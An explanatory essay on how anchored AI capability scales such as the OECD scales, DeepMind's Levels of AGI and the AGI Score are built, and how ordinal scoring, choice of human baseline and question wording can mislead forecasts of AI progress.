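# Anchored 0-to-10 scales of AI capability: how they are built and where they mislead forecasters

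## What an anchored index is and what its numbers can mean

An anchored index of AI capability gives a separate score to each of several abilities, with written descriptions that define what some of the scores mean. Researchers, governments and forecasters use such indices to describe how far AI has advanced and, often, how fast it is advancing. For example, a small invented index could score coding and robotics, each from 0 to 10.

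| Score | Coding | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot write a program that runs | Cannot pick up an unfamiliar object |
| 5 | Writes a working program of a few hundred lines from a clear specification | Clears and wipes the table in a kitchen it has never seen |
| 10 | Does all the work of an experienced software engineer, including years of looking after a large system | Does every household and workshop task that a healthy adult can do |
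| Score in the first year | 6 | 2 |

Coding and robotics are the *fields*, the areas that get separate scores. The descriptions at 0, 5 and 10 are the *anchors*. The other scores have no description, so the *rater*, whoever reads the evidence and gives the score, has to decide whether a robot that clears the table but breaks a plate in every third kitchen is a 4 or a 5. The *starting score* is the score on the date from which the index counts progress, here 6 for coding and 2 for robotics. Both descriptions at 10 compare AI with a *human baseline*, which is experienced engineers for coding and ordinary healthy adults for robotics. Ten is also the *ceiling*, so an AI that wrote better software than any engineer alive would still score 10, however much it improved.

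Real indices are larger. The AGI Score of 2025 has ten fields worth ten points each, and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, rates AI on nine abilities with five levels each. The OECD built its scales partly to be readable, because anyone can follow a description of what a machine can do, while a minister can do little with a bare test result and even AI researchers struggle to relate such results to real tasks. A panel of experts can also pick a level for abilities that lack formal tests, such as social interaction and creativity. Because every ability has the same five levels, a reader can see on one page where AI is well advanced and where it has barely started. The OECD also expects human abilities to stay roughly the same, so a scale based on them should remain useful while AI changes quickly.

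### Four kinds of scale

Whether one can add, average or plot scores such as a 6 depends on the rule used to assign them. The standard account of such rules came out of a dispute about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether sensation can be measured. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what measurement is. The Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that to measure is to assign numerals to things by a rule, and that different rules give different kinds of scale. One can identify the kind of scale by asking how far the numbers could change and still serve their purpose.

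| Scale | Everyday example | Changes that lose nothing | What two numbers can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any exchange that leaves each player with a different number | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals, by which one scratches which | Any change that keeps the order | Higher or lower |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another | How much higher |
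| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | How many times as much |

Temperature is a useful analogy. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. In Fahrenheit, these temperatures are 50, 68 and 86, so the two gaps are still equal, at 18 degrees each. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50.

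The invented index is ordinal. A rater matches what AI can do to descriptions ordered by difficulty, and the procedure doesn't check whether going from 2 to 3 in robotics is as large a gain as going from 8 to 9. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) grades how much of an ability a task demands, from 0 to 5. Its designers meant these levels to form a ratio scale with a true zero, and they add that researchers usually treat an ordinal scale with five or more levels as interval or ratio. Neither the designers' intention nor the number of levels shows that the steps are equal. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the four types of scale to AI, but its only example of an interval scale is hypothetical, a capability score that a statistical model estimates from test results.

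### What survives a change of labels

An *order-preserving relabelling* is any change of the numbers that keeps their order. It loses no information on an ordinal scale, so it offers a quick test of what a score can support. For example, raters might give robotics 2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 6 in the third. If we halve every label on the scale and square the result, 0 stays 0, 2 becomes 1, 4 stays 4, 6 becomes 9 and 10 becomes 25. The descriptions stay in the same order, and the raters' judgements of the robots are unchanged. Taking square roots of the original labels would be equally legitimate.

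| Labels | First year | Second year | Third year | Yearly gains | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2, then 2 | Steady |
| Halved, then squared | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3, then 5 | Speeding up |
| Square roots | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6, then 0.4 | Slowing down |

All three rows carry the same ordinal information, and the ratings give no reason to prefer one of them. (Anyone who dislikes a scale that ends at 25 can multiply the second row by 0.4, which brings the top back to 10 and leaves the shape of the curve alone.)

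Some statements remain true in every row, such as "robotics is higher than last year." "Robotics has reached level 5" also remains true, because the description at 5 moves to 6.25 and the third-year score moves to 9, which is still above it. Statements about how many times more capable a field has become, or how far along the scale it is, do change. Robotics looked twice as capable in the second year as in the first, 4 against 2, but after squaring it looks four times as capable. A field that seemed halfway there at 5 out of 10 is now a quarter of the way, at 6.25 out of 25.

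Anchored scores also can't support the claim that progress has slowed, which forecasters often rely on. If robotics scores 2, 4, 6 and 7 over four years, its gains are two, two and one, which most people would call a slowdown. But if each score is replaced by 2 raised to that power, the scores become 4, 16, 64 and 128, and the gains rise from 12 to 48 to 64. A forecaster can still report how long AI took to get from one level to another, because time has fixed units.

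Psychologists ran into the same difficulty in memory research, and Mayo-Wilson's *Measured Inference* works through the case. Two groups of people try to recall a string of letters after a short wait and again after a longer one. Between the two tests, the chance of a correct answer falls by about 0.25 in the first group and by about 0.08 in the second. In 1978 the psychologist Loftus argued that these results don't show that the first group forgets faster. If the chance of recall rises with the underlying strength of a memory along a curve, the same results can fit a loss of strength of 0.2 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, which would mean that the second group forgets faster. Claims that one group forgets faster, or that AI progress has slowed, compare differences, and comparing differences requires an interval scale.

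### When treating ratings as numbers is safe

If the scores on an ordinal scale are relabelled without changing their order, the median still falls on the same case, but the mean may fall in a different place among the cases. Stevens therefore concluded that, strictly speaking, nobody should average ordinal scores. He admitted, though, that people who did so often got fruitful results, and he thought that outlawing the practice would probably serve no good purpose. He wrote that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

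Researchers have mostly kept averaging ordinal ratings. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* reports a survey of articles that mentioned Likert scales (ratings such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") in three psychology journals. All the surveyed articles that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as true quantities.

*Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) is the best-known defence of using statistics that a scale's type is said to forbid. The two statisticians argue that choosing statistics by scale type does not work, because the forbidden ones have produced useful findings in many situations. They also deny that a set of numbers has a fixed type. At a reception they describe, the hosts gave out numbered tickets at the door, starting from 1, and later drew 126 in a raffle. The number served only as a name for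 picking the winner, but one guest correctly used it as a count when he looked around and remarked that the room did not seem to hold 126 people.

The guest could do that because she also knew that the hosts had handed out the tickets in order. A rater has no comparable knowledge of the steps between anchors unless someone gathers it. Mayo-Wilson makes a related point with a staff survey on a 1-to-7 scale, in which men's satisfaction with a company policy averages 3.2 and women's 2.1. The difference between the two sets of answers is a statistical finding that requires no theory of scales, but concluding that the men and women hold different attitudes requires further assumptions about how answers relate to attitudes. Similarly, we can observe that the average rating rose by a point, but to say how much AI improved, we need assumptions about how ratings relate to capability.

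Studies disagree about how much harm it does in practice to treat ranks as quantities. *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* analysed one real survey both ways and reached practically the same conclusions. It suggests that this may be because the survey had many answers with similar distributions. An index with one score per field per year has far fewer data points. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, by contrast, demonstrates that treating ranks as quantities can produce effects that do not exist and hide ones that do.

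The largest test so far comes from research on happiness. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) first asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to space the labels of a 0-to-10 life-satisfaction question along a line to match what they had meant by them. They measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value, which gives 0 for equal steps and 1 for a scale with a single jump. The average was between 0.15 and 0.20, so people's steps were only mildly uneven. Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers. For about 60% of them, some relabelling that kept the answers in the same order could reverse the sign of the effect. When they allowed only relabellings no more uneven than people's own use of the scale, the share fell to about 25%, and among the papers' statistically significant main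 results it fell almost to zero.

Estimates of size were much less robust than estimates of direction. Using American polling data, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would make up for the unhappiness of losing a job. The answer was about $226,000 a year assuming equal steps, but could lie anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000 with a bend of 0.2.

The relabelling that turned the invented index's 2, 4, 6 into 1, 4, 9 has a bend of about 0.19 by their measure, taken over the eleven labels of a 0-to-10 scale. That is no more than the bend in ordinary people's answers to a satisfaction question, but it is enough to turn steady progress into acceleration. There is no reason to expect the bend in an AI index to be as small, because its steps come from written descriptions, and the distance between two neighbouring descriptions depends on where their writers happened to place them.

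Larroulet Philippi's *Against Prohibition* states exactly how equal the steps on a scale must be for the most common calculation, comparing two averages. Sometimes the size of the steps doesn't matter. If group A's share of members at or below a level is never larger than group B's, and is smaller for at least one level, then A has the higher average however the levels are renumbered, as long as their order is kept. Happiness ratings by income in the United States pass this test. In the richest group, 4% called themselves "not very happy", against 13% of the poorest, and 41% chose "fairly happy" or lower, against 68% of the poorest.

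In less tidy cases only some of the steps matter. Suppose four robots were rated 2, 2, 3 and 3 last year and four were rated 1, 2, 3 and 8 this year (Larroulet Philippi uses these figures for minerals). The average has risen from 2.5 to 3.5. A 2 and a 3 appear in both years and cancel out, which leaves 2 and 3 last year to compare with 1 and 8 this year. This year's robots are therefore better on average if the step from 1 to 2 is smaller than the five steps from 3 to 8 combined, even if the steps are unequal. Someone who knows the descriptions well may be quite sure that this condition holds. Someone who only thinks it more likely than not should still count the ratings as some evidence that this year's robots are better, and if they began at even odds, they should end up as confident in that conclusion as in the condition.

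Larroulet Philippi's main example is an anchored scale. The German mineralogist Friedrich Mohs graded hardness from 1 to 10 and tied each number to a reference mineral, with fluorite at 4, quartz at 7 and diamond at 10. Textbooks use it as the standard example of an ordinal scale, because the basic test is which mineral scratches which. But Mohs wanted more than a ranking, so he tried many minerals, with a file as well as by scratching, and picked ones that would keep the steps from being too unequal. Later researchers pressed a point into the minerals, measured the dent, and found that he had partly succeeded. Up to 9, each step is about 60% larger than the one before, while the last step, to diamond, is much larger than the rest. Larroulet Philippi calls the steps below 9 not wildly unequal, which is fair for neighbouring steps, but the growth compounds across the range. At 60% a step,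 the climb from 8 to 9 is about 27 times the climb from 1 to 2.

The same reasoning applies to the apparent slowdown in robotics, where the score rose from 4 to 6 in the third year and from 6 to 7 in the fourth. The slowdown is real if the step from 6 to 7 is smaller than the two steps from 4 to 6 combined, as it is when all steps are equal. But if the steps grow as they do on the Mohs scale, and the step from 4 to 5 counts as 1, the gains are 2.60 in the third year and 2.56 in the fourth, and the slowdown almost disappears.

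## Defining the levels and full human performance

The distance between two levels depends on where the scale's writers placed the descriptions. In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the OECD gives a fairly full account of how it wrote its scales, working for five years with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the draft. Some judged whether the scales together covered enough, and others checked single scales in their own specialism.

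Before writing the levels, the OECD chose nine broad abilities to score: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Labour economists now usually study automation task by task, but the OECD chose abilities because a modern economy has thousands of distinct work tasks, and most of them draw on several abilities at once.

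Each ability has five levels, ordered by how hard they are for AI. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving pages in a web search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between follow the main steps in the development of each ability, with the steps AI had already taken at the bottom and those still to come at the top. This largely determines the score in advance. The experts rated AI at 2 or 3 on all nine scales as of November 2024, and the OECD concedes in its *Overview of current AI capabilities* that this result follows indirectly from how it built the scales. A group using the same method in 2018 would presumably have rated AI at 2 or 3 as well.

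The order of the upper levels is partly a forecast, because the writers had to guess which of the abilities AI still lacked would arrive last. Their guesses about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts, differ between scales. The knowledge scale places the solution only at level 5, while the metacognition scale places the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. If AI acquires abilities in a different order, a system could fit much of the level 5 description and still fail the level 4 one.

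### The language scale, level by level

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro based the OECD's language scale on six dimensions. The table splits each level's description by dimension and adds the scale's typical task for that level.

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Matches keywords | Produces grammatical language | Reliably gets meanings right | Interprets context appropriately | Captures style, tone and humour |
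| Text, speech, images | Text only | Two of them | Most kinds of input | All kinds | Mixed input from real surroundings |
| Languages | One | Those with the most data | A variety, even with modest data | Very many, some with little data | Any, learned on the fly from small datasets |
| Knowledge | None | One body of text | Several bodies of text | The whole web | The world in real time |
| Reasoning | None | Basic problem solving | Some logic and social reasoning | Analysis of complex subjects | Critical thinking |
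| Learning | People write the rules | Retraining, perhaps with a new design | Extra training of a finished model | Continuous, with no major redesign between versions | Lifelong, with no pauses to consolidate |
| Typical task | Keyword search | Parsing grammar | Scoring essays | Dialogue | Describing videos |

Each level therefore combines six requirements, and AI can meet some without meeting the others. In November 2024, language models such as GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, had wide knowledge and worked in many languages, but they reasoned unreliably and could not learn from use. The experts judged them to be on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 and settled on 3.

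Whether language models should have been rated 3 depends on which version of the OECD's rating rule is used. The rating is meant to be the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. In its chapter on method, the OECD requires AI to manage "all aspects" of the ability up to that level, which would have put language models at 2, but in the chapter that gives the ratings it requires only "most aspects", which puts them at 3. The typical tasks for each level do little to settle the question, because dialogue belongs to level 4 and ChatGPT was built for dialogue.

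The choice of rule also affects how progress looks. Suppose AI was at level 5 on five of the dimensions and level 2 on reasoning. It would score 2 under the "all" rule and 5 under the "most" rule. If reasoning then improved to level 4, the "all" score would rise to 4 and the "most" score would stay at 5. Someone who saw only the overall level would conclude that language ability had improved sharply under the first rule and not at all under the second.

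Bundling can also give very different systems the same score. On the social interaction scale, the OECD puts ChatGPT and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2. ChatGPT remembers conversations well but has no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is much worse at solving social problems. On the problem-solving scale, language models could take in a problem stated in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but the kinds of problems they solved reliably were closer to level 1. The overall rating of 2 came from specialised planning software.

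### Descriptions, percentiles and finished tasks

Raters can apply descriptions of abilities, like the OECD's, without formal tests, but they need to know the leading systems well, including how they fail. They also need to understand words such as "reliably" and "nuanced" as the writers did, and even well-informed raters can interpret these words differently. Some of the OECD's descriptions also mix what a system can do with how engineers maintain it. In the learning row, levels 2 and 4 differ partly in whether a new version needs a new design, but a developer could change the design without changing anything a user would notice.

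A second kind of anchor is the percentage of people that an AI outperforms. The best-known scale of this type is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do). *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines six levels of performance and gives examples of systems built for a narrow purpose.

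| Level | Performance required | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
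| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system is assigned a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at level 1, because it matched the median skilled adult at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. They did not list the tasks that count or say how many a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high and probably short of 100%. Their scheme classes systems as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who grade generality by how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

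A percentile rating can be less objective than it looks, because the rater needs to know how a suitable group of people does on the same task, and often nobody has tested them. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a way to collect that data. Their team at Google DeepMind included Morris and two co-authors from the earlier scale. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would give people and AI systems the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. Each system's profile would show what share of the human sample it beats in each faculty. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical. The team judged existing tests inadequate for the purpose, with especially large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

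Even with perfect data, percentiles measure an AI's progress against the spread of human ability. If a skill follows a bell curve, going from the 50th to the 90th percentile takes 1.28 standard deviations and going from the 90th to the 99th takes 1.04, so the two steps are nearly equal by that measure. But the size of a standard deviation varies greatly between skills. Almost all adults can name the objects in a kitchen, so the 50th and 99th percentiles nearly coincide and a small improvement could carry an AI from Competent to Exceptional. In mathematics, those percentiles are years of study apart. An AI may therefore rise quickly through the levels only because people differ little at the skill being tested.

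The third kind of anchor is a task that AI has either done or not done. It is the easiest kind to rate, because the rater only has to find out whether AI has done the task, but "done" is hard to define. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of American adults and 91% of staff at the AI developer Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. To check that prediction, somebody would have to decide how much human help is allowed and who judges whether a discovery is at Nobel level. Prize committees can take decades to make that judgment.

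Some anchors of this kind describe events that nobody is likely to observe. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which they define as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so a rater has to infer what it would prefer. Lifland and colleagues had been estimating the date from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but they admit it is unclear what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does.

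Completing one task may also reveal little about a system's other abilities. Morris and colleagues discuss five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed as tests of general intelligence, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. A system that fails them may well lack general intelligence, but it is unclear whether a system that passes has it, since developers can build a system for a known list of tasks. An anchor that records only whether a task has been completed also shows no progress until a system passes. Forecasters who want a question with a clear answer usually accept this limitation, but an index meant to show gradual change needs many such tasks of graded difficulty.

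### Which humans, and under what conditions

All these kinds of anchors usually refer to people at some point on the scale, most often the top. The meaning of "human level" then depends on several decisions, including which people to compare AI with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the source of the AGI Score, sets 100% at the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". The Levels of AGI compare AI with adults who have the skill in question, so only people fluent in English count when the task is writing English. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the skill.

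The last two sound similar but can give very different results. Suppose one adult in twenty can program, and an AI programs exactly as well as the median programmer. It is at the 50th percentile of programmers but the 97.5th percentile of all adults, because it beats the 95% who cannot program and half of the 5% who can. It is barely Competent on the 2023 scale but close to the top of the chart by the 2026 method.

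Anthropic's Claude, one of the leading coding models of 2026, shows how far the choice can move a real system.

| Human baseline for coding | Where Claude stands |
|---|---|
| Adults with at least a secondary education | Above nearly all of them, since few can program |
| Adults who can program | Above the median on simple tasks, a mark that leading language models had reached by 2023; harder work needs a sample of programmers doing the same work |
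| All the human engineers at a leading AI company | Below: in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues still treated the Automated Coder as a future event |

Coding would already have scored 10 on an index that set 10 at the first baseline, whereas setting it at the third would still leave forecasters some progress to predict.

The last row compares one AI with many people, a comparison that scales often make implicitly. The OECD presents level 5 as human equivalence, but level 5 in language includes learning any language on the fly, and level 5 in social interaction includes an unlimited social memory. No individual meets either requirement. Humanity as a whole speaks every living language, so the language requirement makes some sense if "human" means all people together.

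A similar shift happens when a scale applies an average field by field. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties. Most adults would not meet this standard, even though each threshold is only the median. If the ten abilities were independent, one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to go together, which makes such people more common, but the figure would still be only one in 11 if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed.

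Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, and suggest deciding case by case. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, it makes more sense to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI together with the tools its developers built in, because it is getting harder to separate the model from the rest of the system. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. It can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a test of its memory becomes a test of its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues argue that the people should at least have the same tools as the AI.

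Finally, a scale can measure typical results or the best ones. An AI that succeeds at a task half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. A demonstration may show only that the AI can succeed once, while the OECD's requirement of robust and reliable performance is closer to succeeding every time. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But they thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users did not know how to write the instructions that produced its best work. The same ambiguity affects the human side of the comparison, because people also fall short of their best when they are tired.

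### Every task or every occupation

A 2023 survey suggests that the description of the endpoint can change a forecast by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

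Respondents expected full automation of occupations to come 69 years after machines could do every task better than people. This is odd, because an occupation is either a large task or a collection of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later. Respondents to the earlier surveys also put occupations later, forecasting 2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations in 2016, and 2060 and 2164 in 2022.

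Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average passed 50%. People often call the resulting dates medians, but 2047 was not the middle of the researchers' individual answers. Adamczewski (2024) reports the raw answers separately in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and they show that the gap did not come from this procedure.

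| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The question format also affected the forecasts within each column. Half of the researchers named years for given probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for given years. For tasks, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Adamczewski also merged the two endpoints into one forecast, using the median of the curves instead of their average, and arrived at 2073. He had very little confidence that the median was the better choice.

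The survey did not test whether changing "task" to "occupation" was enough by itself to make forecasts 70 years later, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after a series of others, on when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and on which job would be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon first may well make full automation seem further off. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, say they do not know the cause, but add that people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

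The survey shows that two questions that should have nearly the same answer can, together with their surrounding text, produce forecasts many decades apart. That gap is much larger than the 13 years by which the forecast date for tasks moved between 2022 and 2023, a change the researchers could attribute to a year of rapid progress. Different people answered the two questions, so the result does not show that any individual was inconsistent. To isolate the effect of the wording, a study would have to change only the definition and keep the preamble and warm-up questions the same.

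The same survey included something close to an anchored index. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human level their own area had come since they started working in it, then extended that rate into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24-year forecast for every task and far from the 93-year forecast for every occupation. This only weakly supports the 2047 date for every task, because the projection assumes that equal fractions of progress take equal amounts of work, and reaching human level in one area requires less than reaching it in every task or every occupation.

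Definitions also change when other writers restate them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the survey's 2047 milestone as machines carrying out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A reader of the review would take 2047 as the forecast for a much less demanding milestone.

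Newer surveys use different endpoints, so their results do not directly update the older dates. According to the same review, the median member of a 2025 expert panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which does not specify what AI would be able to do. In October 2026, Sacher and colleagues found a gap similar to the one between tasks and occupations. While 39% of American adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, only 5% of American workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. These answers are compatible, because producing one brilliant result differs from doing most of an ordinary job reliably. They suggest that many people would expect AI to reach the top of a scale much later if the scale described their own work.

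The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, were further off.

### Above human level

The ceiling at human performance already matters in mathematics. The OECD is considering extending the scales to cover what it calls qualitatively superhuman abilities, meaning things that people cannot do at all. It distinguishes these from quantitatively superhuman performance, in which AI does what people do but faster, more accurately or with more data. AI is often quantitatively superhuman at tasks on the lowest levels of the existing scales. For example, the planning software that scored a 2 for problem solving is superhuman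 at logistics. An AI system can therefore have a low score and still outperform every human at the tasks the low levels describe.

DeepMind's scale already has a superhuman level, for systems that outperform 100% of humans. Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold at this level because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists. They reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reaches this level across a wide range of tasks. Such a system might also have skills that people lack, such as communicating with animals. The OECD objects that outperforming everyone is abstract and hard to measure.

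If an AI beats all of 1,000 randomly chosen people, 0.3% of the population could still be better than it, because a sample of that size would miss all of those people about one time in twenty. In a country with 100 million adults, that is 300,000 people. Testing against recognised champions works better where they exist, as in chess, but nobody knows who is best at attention or social cognition. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in their sample, but chose the 99th percentile for their strongest profile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

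DeepMind's top level gives the same score, 5, to a system that narrowly beats the best human and to one that is a thousand times faster and never errs. Percentiles cannot separate them because both already outperform everyone. Burnell and colleagues expect AI to develop abilities that do not fit their ten faculties, and point out that some systems already perceive their surroundings by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Such abilities have no human baseline, so their anchors would have to describe the work itself, such as the smallest object a system can detect at 100 metres.

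## Turning evidence into a score and setting the starting point

The AGI Score shows in unusual detail how a rater turns test results into a number. *A Definition of AGI* splits each of the ten fields into smaller skills, most worth one to four points. For each skill it gives example tasks, a pass mark on a published test, or both. It also reports the points its team gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

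| Field (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, writing, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, working out what others believe, planning, adapting | 0 | 7 |
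| Working memory | Holding text, sounds and images in mind for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas and words quickly, and not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and short videos | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
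| Speed | Ten simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The first release of *A Definition of AGI* put GPT-5 at 58%. Its summary table listed 5 points for working memory, but the separate skills in that field add up to 4. The project's website now gives 57%.

The fields come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones based on how people's results on different tests correlate. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also worked on the AGI Score, has published a list of 16 broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces. The list includes smell, touch and bodily movement, which the AGI Score leaves out because its designers wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs.

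*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that people who take the fields of their definition from an established theory cannot revise the theory to suit themselves, which helps to keep the threshold in place. But the theory does not settle how to adapt a human test to a machine, which kinds of input to use, or what counts as remembering, so someone still has to decide.

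### From a test to points

Auditory processing is a good field to follow, because GPT-5's 6 out of 10 combines several kinds of evidence.

| Skill | Points available | How to earn them | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 4 | 2 for getting fewer than 5.83% of words wrong on clear recordings, 2 more for fewer than 12.69% on noisier ones | 4 |
| Voice | 3 | 2 for speech that sounds natural, 1 for conversation without long delays or interruptions | 2 |
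| Phonetic coding | 1 | Tasks such as saying "glint" without the "l" | 0 |
| Rhythm | 1 | Tasks such as repeating a beat | 0 |
| Musical judgement | 1 | Tasks such as hearing which of two notes is higher | 0 |

Speech recognition comes closest to ordinary measurement. Both pass marks are human error rates on a standard collection of recordings, and a computer can count the wrong words. A model that gets 5.8% of words wrong on the clear recordings earns two points, and one that gets 5.9% wrong earns none. A model that makes almost no mistakes earns the same two points as one that barely passes.

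Somebody has to listen to the model to score its voice. *A Definition of AGI* suggests a couple of lines for the model to read aloud and a conversation about any topic of interest, but it sets no pass mark and no number of listeners. The graders judged that GPT-5 transcribed speech as well as people do and had a fairly good voice, but they gave it no points for phonetic coding, rhythm or music. Someone who sees only its score of 6 might think it does everything with sound a little more than half as well as a person.

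Other fields use percentiles. To test whether a model can find a hidden rule, the graders use private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which one has to work out which shape completes a pattern. A model below the 50th percentile of people gets nothing, one from the 50th up to the 90th gets one point, and one at the 90th or above gets two. The graders do this once with the puzzles described in words and once with pictures, for a maximum of four. GPT-5 got two. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that the leading models did worse than most people on the pictures but better than most people on the descriptions, so both of GPT-5's points probably came from the words. (Khoja is one of the designers of the AGI Score.)

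*A Definition of AGI* usually treats passing a dataset as necessary for the points but not sufficient. Developers sometimes train a model on questions very like those in a well-known test, so the paper has graders rephrase questions or use similar new ones before they trust a high result. It also lets graders switch to better tests as they appear. This should help the definition last, but people who grade models a few years apart may use different tests, so part of the difference between their scores would come from the tests.

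### All or nothing

Most skills on the AGI Score earn all their points or none. GPT-5 lost several points this way despite results well above zero.

| Skill | Points available | Requirement | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not making up facts | 4 | Made-up answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts | More than 30% |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | Above 80% on each of five tests | 70.8% on part of SPACE, one of the five |
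| Spatial navigation memory | 1 | Above 80% on one test and above 90% on another, MindCube | 59.7% on MindCube |

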